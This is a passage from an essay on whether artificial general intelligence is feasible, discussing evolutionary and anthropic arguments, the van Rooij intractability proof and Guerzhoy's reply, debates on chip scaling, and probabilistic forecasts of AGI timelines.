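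Takahashi and Hayashi's measures make no reference to people, but someone still has to choose what the system should learn. In the maze, the measures count what it learns about the layout but not about the colour of the walls. Takahashi and Hayashi acknowledge that this choice is part of the benchmark, and that scores are comparable only between systems given the same test. This choice can change which system scores higher, as can Legg and Hutter's choice of reference machine.

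The measures are useful for comparing two robots on the same job, but they are poor measures of intelligence. If the task were to learn a long random number, a memory stick that copied it using little energy would get an excellent score for learning, although it couldn't do anything with the number. Takahashi and Hayashi accept that a high score for learning doesn't guarantee success at achieving goals. Dividing by energy also turns the score into a measure of efficiency. If two students learn the same amount in an hour, nobody would call the one who burns more calories less intelligent.

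Physicists who define intelligence without reference to human beings still disagree about which ratio to use. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, defines it as the useful physical work a system brings about towards a goal, divided by the information it irreversibly processes. On that definition, a simple controller that sets a heavy crane moving with a few decisions could score higher than a program that learns a great deal but moves nothing.

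## If machine intelligence is physically possible, is it feasible?

The laws of physics leave ample room for a machine that computes more than a brain does, but other obstacles could still prevent people from building an AGI. "Possible" can mean several things, and an argument that establishes one of them may leave the others open:

- Something is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it.
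- A task is computable if some program would complete it, given unlimited time and memory.
- A task is tractable if some program can complete it with time and memory that grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, such as its square or cube.
- A method is discoverable if people can find it.
- A machine is affordable if people can pay to build and run it.
- People may achieve something by a given date, later, or never.

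Perfect chess is computable, because a program could in principle work through every possible game, but on larger and larger boards the work grows too fast to be tractable. A tractable method can also go undiscovered for a long time. Mathematicians had studied prime numbers for over two thousand years before 2002, when three computer scientists found a test for them that is provably tractable and doesn't rely on chance. Cost matters too. Concorde could carry passengers faster than sound, but its airlines gave it up in 2003, and part of the reason was that it was so expensive to run. Timing is also hard to predict. People first landed on the Moon in 1969, so someone who predicted in 1900 that it would happen by 1950 would have been wrong about the date, even though a landing was physically possible.

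### Birds, the Sun and bacteria

An existence proof shows only that something is physically possible. Nature contains existence proofs for several things that engineers have wanted to build, and their success in building them has varied widely.

People knew from watching birds that something heavier than air can fly, and in 1903 they flew a powered aeroplane without feathers or flapping wings. We know from the Sun that fusing hydrogen releases enormous amounts of energy, but the Sun's own weight squeezes its core, and no reactor can do that. Many reactor designs instead heat the fuel to more than 100 million degrees, several times hotter than the Sun's core, and hold it in place with magnets. Physicists have worked on fusion power since the 1950s without producing a commercial power station. In 2022 a laser experiment in California released more energy from fusion than the lasers delivered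 to the fuel, but the lasers drew about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the fusion released.

Bacteria show that a small factory can copy itself. In good conditions, the gut bacterium *E. coli* does so in about twenty minutes. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the 1940s how a machine might copy itself, but no factory built by people can yet turn raw materials into another complete factory.

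The brain is like the bird in that it works under ordinary conditions, at body temperature and on 20 watts, so engineers don't have to reproduce the conditions inside a star. But it is more like the bacterium in that it grows from a single cell by a process that no engineer can carry out by hand. Engineers could ignore feathers because they had found another way to get lift. They can ignore most of what brains do only if there is another way to get intelligence, and the existence of brains doesn't show whether there is.

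### Can engineers do what evolution did?

Chalmers argues that because evolution produced intelligence, people can discover how to build it. Evolution is an undirected process, so people, who can pursue intelligence deliberately, should get there faster. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two versions of this argument in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*

The first version of the evolutionary argument is that if a blind process produced human intelligence, designs for intelligence can't be very rare or well hidden, so engineers will probably find one. The second is that engineers could repeat the process. They could create many programs, keep those that do best on some test, copy them with random changes, and continue until something intelligent appears. This would require enough computing power to match what evolution did.

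Both versions assume that intelligence wasn't extremely hard for evolution to produce. Shulman and Bostrom point out that we can't infer this simply from the fact that evolution produced it here. They compare the possibility that most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with the possibility that only one in 10^1000 does. In both cases, everyone who is around to ask the question lives on a planet where evolution succeeded. This is an observation selection effect. Similarly, a reporter who interviewed only lottery winners would find that every one of them had won, whether the odds were one in ten or one in ten million.

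Philosophers disagree about what people should infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main answers with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

According to the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of some set of observers, here everyone God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only one person in a hundred is in those rooms. Your room number is therefore 100 times more likely after heads, and the probability of heads rises to 100/101.

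The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence that there are many observers. Before you see your number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Seeing your number cancels this factor exactly, so heads and tails become equally likely.

The difference is enormous for the question of how hard intelligence was to evolve. Under SIA, people who start out undecided should think intelligence is about 10^1000 times as likely to be easy to evolve as hard, because easy evolution would produce so many more observers like them. Almost no evidence could outweigh that. Shulman and Bostrom say that even if the other evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times likelier, someone who accepts SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence was not hard to evolve. They acknowledge that some people will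 object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence. SIA also implies that anyone who gives any chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves should be certain that they live in one.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), if the reference class consists of intelligent beings that evolved, our existence is no evidence of how likely intelligence is to evolve, since all of them come from planets where it did. People who use SSA therefore need evidence that is free of this selection effect.

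### What the history of life can add

One source of such evidence is intelligence outside our own ancestry. Observers are bound to find that their own ancestors became intelligent, but they need not also find clever crows, octopuses and elephants. The existence of these animals suggests that evolution could get from a very simple nervous system to memory, learning and tool use without extraordinary luck.

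Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons for caution. A crow's abilities might depend on a design that can't be extended to human-level reasoning, just as making a chess program better at chess can't turn it into a general one. All these animals also inherited nerve cells from a common ancestor, and they may have inherited some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible but was very unlikely to arise. No other species has reached the human level, but this may mean little, because the first species to get there may take over the role and prevent others from following.

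The timing of evolution also suggests that intelligence required only a few "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing one such step is roughly proportional to the time available, and the chance of completing n of them in order is proportional to that time raised to the power n. Earth can probably support life for about 5.5 billion years in all, and people appeared after 80 per cent of that time, with about 1.1 billion years left. If there were seven hard steps, then of the planets that completed them all, 0.8^7, or 21 per cent, would have finished this early, as the economist Robin Hanson calculated. With twenty steps the share would be about 1 per cent, and with a hundred it would be about two in ten billion.

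This limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. Shulman and Bostrom use an example of Hanson's in which a burglar has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about burglars who succeed. Successful burglars will have spent an average of perhaps fifteen minutes on a hard lock, even if picking it would normally take a million years. Similarly, a single step in our past might have been almost impossibly unlikely, and the record would look much as it does. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that this is probably the case. We have no particular reason to expect the typical time needed to evolve intelligence to be close to the lifetime of a planet. If it were much shorter, we would expect to have appeared much earlier, which leaves mainly the possibility that it is much longer.

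How much the hard steps matter for AI depends on when they occurred. If the unlikely event was the origin of life or of complex cells, engineers can ignore it, because computers don't need cells. The evidence is best for the period that matters to engineers, after nervous systems appeared. Clever animals evolved several times in that period, and the model allows at most one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but doesn't defeat it.

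Even then, the argument from evolution has to assume that engineers can also do what evolution did. Something can be easy for a process that has a planet and a billion years to work with and still be hard for a few thousand researchers. Shulman and Bostrom say that any optimism about the researchers has to come from evidence other than evolution.

### The computation needed to repeat evolution

The second version of the argument relies on a computer to do the searching rather than on the skill of researchers, so Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing that would take. They counted only nervous systems. The world contains about 10^19 insects, and if each has about 10^5 neurons, as a fruit fly does, insects have about 10^24 neurons in total. They multiplied this by ten to allow for all other animals.

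A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of the neuron's life, and a realistic electrical model takes 1.2 million. More detail could raise that by a factor of up to 10,000, while models that treat groups of neurons together could take 100 to 1,000 times fewer operations than the simple one. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer would also have to run a billion times faster than life. Shulman and Bostrom put the result between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s. The top of that range follows from their inputs:

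10^25 neurons × 10^10 operations a second × 10^9 = 10^44.

For their lowest estimate, the inputs they list seem to give about 10^34 instead of 10^31. The difference hardly affects their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10^16, and computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. At that rate, a century of progress would make them about 10^15 times more powerful, enough to reach 10^31 but not 10^34.

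Engineers could produce intelligence more efficiently than evolution did. Evolution wasn't directed at intelligence, and much of it involved other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. It also keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding this waste could reduce the computation needed to repeat evolution by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that nobody could tell which. The estimate is therefore too uncertain to show whether repeating evolution is feasible.

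Nobody made the leading AI systems of 2026 this way, either. Developers train a language model by adjusting its numbers a little at a time so that it better predicts text written by people. The model therefore starts from the products of an intelligence that had already evolved. This might make it unnecessary to repeat most of evolution's work, but only if people's writing and behaviour contain enough information for a machine to learn from, and learning from them is tractable.

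### Is learning human behaviour tractable?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed to have proved that machine intelligence isn't feasible. Unlike most arguments against AGI, theirs doesn't reject the comparison between minds and computers. They call the idea that human cognition is a form of computation "a useful conceptual tool" for their field. So they can accept that some program would behave like a person and still deny that anyone could find it by training on data.

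They define a problem called AI-by-Learning. An imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people did in them. She has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B(s) is the set of behaviours appropriate in s. The fraction is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is appropriate. If there are 1,000 possible replies to a remark and 10 of them make sense, that chance is 1 per cent. The program has to beat it by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than a polynomial allows. Dr Ingenia's method doesn't have to work every time. This is a very low standard for human-like behaviour, so a proof that nobody can meet it would be a strong result.

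The proof is a reduction, meaning it shows that anyone who could solve this problem could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be hard. Perfect-vs-Chance starts with a source of examples, each a string of 0s and 1s followed by an answer of 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every answer correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the task is to determine which.

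Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could use it to produce a program by treating the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours. Her program would get perhaps 60 per cent of new examples right if a perfect program exists, and about 50 per cent, the rate expected by chance, if none does. With enough new examples she could tell which case holds, and so solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

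But that problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would also provide a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, such as a sudoku of any size. Most computer scientists believe that some of those problems have no fast method, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, Dr Ingenia's method can't exist. *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, by van Rooij and her co-authors, concludes that any AI systems people create in the short run are "at best decoys", which distort our picture of our own thinking.

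### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. They introduce the problem with examples drawn from human behaviour, but their reduction uses examples from any source that a computer can sample from efficiently. Dr Ingenia's method might work very well on human behaviour and fail on the strange strings of Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case it would not solve any problem known to be hard.

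If the proof assumes that her method works on all sources, the reduction succeeds, but the result is then about learning in general. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that computers can calculate some functions quickly but can't learn them from examples.

To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaced "human behaviour" with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable too, yet neural networks have done it well since 2012. The proof would also show that learning to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than medium grey is intractable, when it is trivial.

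Human behaviour has a lot of structure that an arbitrary source lacks. People's recorded chess moves are almost all legal, for example, and their sentences mostly follow grammar. A learner that starts with suitable assumptions can use this structure. The No Free Lunch theorem allows for this, since it only rules out learning without assumptions. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch journal that reported on a talk by van Rooij, describes her team's intractability theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models", and any assumptions about what people are like would be additional.

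Van Rooij's side could try to repair the proof by finding some part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. People can follow complicated procedures, including ones that scramble a message so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the result. But they usually do this with pencil and paper, and if the training examples include what they wrote down along the way, learning may become much easier. If someone uses a secret code and the examples leave out the key, neither a machine nor a person could learn to predict the message. Guerzhoy thinks a repair would need a precise definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has.

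He is right that the theorem, as stated, doesn't show AGI to be intractable, and he makes clear that he hasn't shown it to be tractable either. Children offer some evidence that it is tractable, since they learn to behave like people in a couple of decades from a limited number of examples. But they start with a brain that evolution prepared for the job, and the theorem doesn't address how hard it would be to discover an equally good starting point for a machine.

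Intractability would also be less decisive against feasibility than it sounds, because it concerns the worst cases as a problem grows without limit. People routinely solve ordinary cases of NP-hard problems, such as drawing up a school timetable. A machine that handled the situations people meet but failed on bizarre ones would do no worse than we do.

### Are chips running out of improvements?

Even if researchers know how to train a machine, they have to pay for it. Dettmers, whose high estimate of the brain's computing power Byrnes criticised, made a different argument in a December 2025 essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. It complains that people who discuss AGI treat computation as an abstract idea, when it is a physical process that takes up space and moves things around.

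Smaller transistors make a chip's arithmetic more efficient, but they do much less to make fetching the numbers efficient. A processor's memory, for example, comes in several layers made with the same technology, and the larger layers are slower simply because their contents are further away. Designers already give most of a chip's area to memory, so adding arithmetic units would achieve little because they would be idle.

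His second premise is that steady progress in any field requires exponentially growing resources. Suppose each step up in an AI system's ability takes ten times as much computation as the last. If chips also become ten times cheaper between steps, each step costs the same, say £10 million. If chips stop improving, the next three steps cost £100 million, £1 billion and £10 billion, and before long nobody can afford another.

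Dettmers thinks chips have nearly stopped improving. He says graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, reached their best performance for the price around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have added features that each helped once, such as faster memory and special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. They have also shortened the numbers from 16 bits to 8 and then 4, and they can't halve a 4-bit number many more times. He expected improvements in how companies connect chips in racks to run out in 2026 or 2027, and thought scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

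Dettmers's conclusion depends partly on his definition of AGI, which requires a machine to do physical work as well. He expects robots to have a limited effect because data about the physical world is expensive to collect. A machine that couldn't fold laundry would fall short of his definition but could still meet the usual one, which covers only cognitive tasks.

Dan Fu replied within days in an essay, *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu is an assistant professor at UC San Diego and a vice-president of Together AI, a company that sells computing for AI, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argues that developers waste most of the computing they already have. Large training runs often use only about 20 per cent of the operations their chips could perform, and finished models often use less than 10 per cent when answering questions. He also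 calls existing models a lagging indicator, because developers trained them on older chips and had not yet made full use of the largest clusters of new ones.

Using wasted capacity would provide more computing, but only a limited amount. Raising utilisation from 20 per cent to 100 per cent would multiply useful computing by five, and this could be done only once. If each step of progress needs ten times as much computing, that is less than one step. Developers also couldn't recover all the wasted capacity, because chips are idle partly while they wait for data, as Dettmers points out. Fu's argument therefore shows that progress could continue for some time after chips stop improving, which contradicts Dettmers's schedule more than his reasoning.

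Larger savings would have to come from several sources at once. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, the chip analyst Patel argues that designing models, low-level software and chips together can turn "a 2x here and a 2x there into 100x". That takes between six and seven separate doublings that don't cancel each other out. It may be achievable, but Patel's figure is a claim about what is possible, not a measurement.

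The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Tests have not shown the plateau that Dettmers suggested Google's latest Gemini model might mark. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply within six months, even with the standard harness, and METR's time horizons became too long for its collection of tasks to measure. But this doesn't refute his claim about chips, because companies can also make progress by buying more of them or by training models better. His claim has some support from the energy needed for a 16-bit operation, which fell by only a little over a third between Nvidia's H100 and the later B200, although energy isn't the same as price. The two years he gave scaling don't run out until the end of 2027.

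Some of the best evidence that progress doesn't depend on better chips comes from Dettmers himself. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), he describes how his small team, starting with 32 GPUs, trained a model to repair software. The team had a larger model look for bugs in correct code. It usually found something to improve, and the smaller model learned from these attempts. Making 7,000 examples took the equivalent of 19 days on one GPU, and the smaller model became as good as the larger one on the code it had trained on. The method did save resources, though someone else had already paid to train the larger model.

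The two men disagree less about how useful AI is than the titles of their essays suggest. In their debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), both recommend that people give much of their work to AI agents, and Dettmers says agents should write 90 per cent of all code and text. He believes AI will spread through the whole economy without ever becoming what he would call AGI.

### Ten steps and a probability of 0.4 per cent

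A forecast has to combine all these obstacles. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did this for a contest run by Open Philanthropy. They agree that AGI is possible and even likely in the long run. What they doubt is that, by 2043, machines will do nearly all valuable work for no more than people cost, which they take to mean less than $25 an hour. They list ten things that would have to happen and estimate the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones have happened:

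| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| Machines learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Good robots become cheap and plentiful | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| Caution prompted by AI doesn't delay it | 90% |
| War doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% |
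| A depression doesn't prevent it | 95% |

Most of these numbers look moderate, and half of them are 70 per cent or more. Multiplied together, they give 0.4 per cent.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". If every step had a probability of 80 per cent, the overall probability would be 11 per cent, and even at 95 per cent per step it would be only 60 per cent. Anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. They reply that the method is fair if it avoids two mistakes, and that they have avoided both.

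One mistake is to overlook alternative routes. If a traveller can reach a town by either of two bridges, multiplying the chances that each is open underestimates her chance of getting there. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that they described the steps generally enough to cover any route. Their claim is more convincing for some steps than for others. Cheap robots, for instance, are necessary only because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's definition includes physical work.

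The other mistake is to treat the steps as more independent than they are. In 1960, someone could have listed ten obstacles to landing on the Moon within the decade, given each a 70 per cent chance of being overcome, and arrived at 3 per cent. But a government determined enough to overcome the first few was likely to pay for the rest. Similarly, a world that had found the algorithms for AGI would have strong reasons to build more chip factories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to take this into account. They say they would have given much lower odds for chips and electricity if they hadn't assumed that AGI was on its way. They also assumed that progress towards AGI would make war and regulation more likely. Nobody can easily check whether they adjusted enough, since few people have practice imagining a world in which six unlikely things have already happened.

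Their lowest number, the 16 per cent chance of low running costs, depends on a disputed estimate of the brain's computing power. They took the brain to perform between 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure, although they allowed for a wide range of error. If better evidence raised that chance to 80 per cent, the total would rise to 2 per cent. Dropping the requirement for robots as well, to match the usual definition of AGI, would raise it to about 3.3 per cent. That is eight times their estimate but still low, so the result doesn't depend on a single doubtful number. It does depend on a demanding standard, which would exclude a machine that could do any office job for $500 an hour, though most people would consider that machine an AGI.

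### Forecasts that differ by decades

Using the same definition, the judges of that contest put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10 and 45 per cent. More recent forecasts disagree just as widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert on the panel expects AGI in 2050, if it arrives before 2100. On the same condition, the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, expects it in 2047. In July 2026, the community's estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032.

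Part of the gap comes from different definitions. The institute asked about a system that does better than 90 per cent of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, which is harder than matching a typical worker in most of them. But definitions can't easily account for all eighteen years, and the rest is disagreement about how quickly the remaining obstacles will be overcome.

Physicalism can't settle that disagreement, because people can accept it whether they expect AGI in 2032, in 2050 or never. An observation favours one forecast over another only if it is more likely when that forecast is right than when the other is. Suppose two friends disagree about whether a third will run a marathon in under four hours next spring. They need to know how far she ran last week and how that compares with the week before, not that the best runners in the world take about two hours.

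Measurements of AI progress can serve the same purpose. If AGI is about six years away, AI systems should soon be finishing, with little help, projects that take a skilled person weeks, in fields where their developers didn't train them to do well on a test. The cost of each finished project should also keep falling. If AGI is 25 years away, at least one of these trends will probably slow. In another report from 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to make the later dates earlier, but by less than the scores alone would suggest, because benchmarks may be worst at measuring the abilities that AI still lacks.
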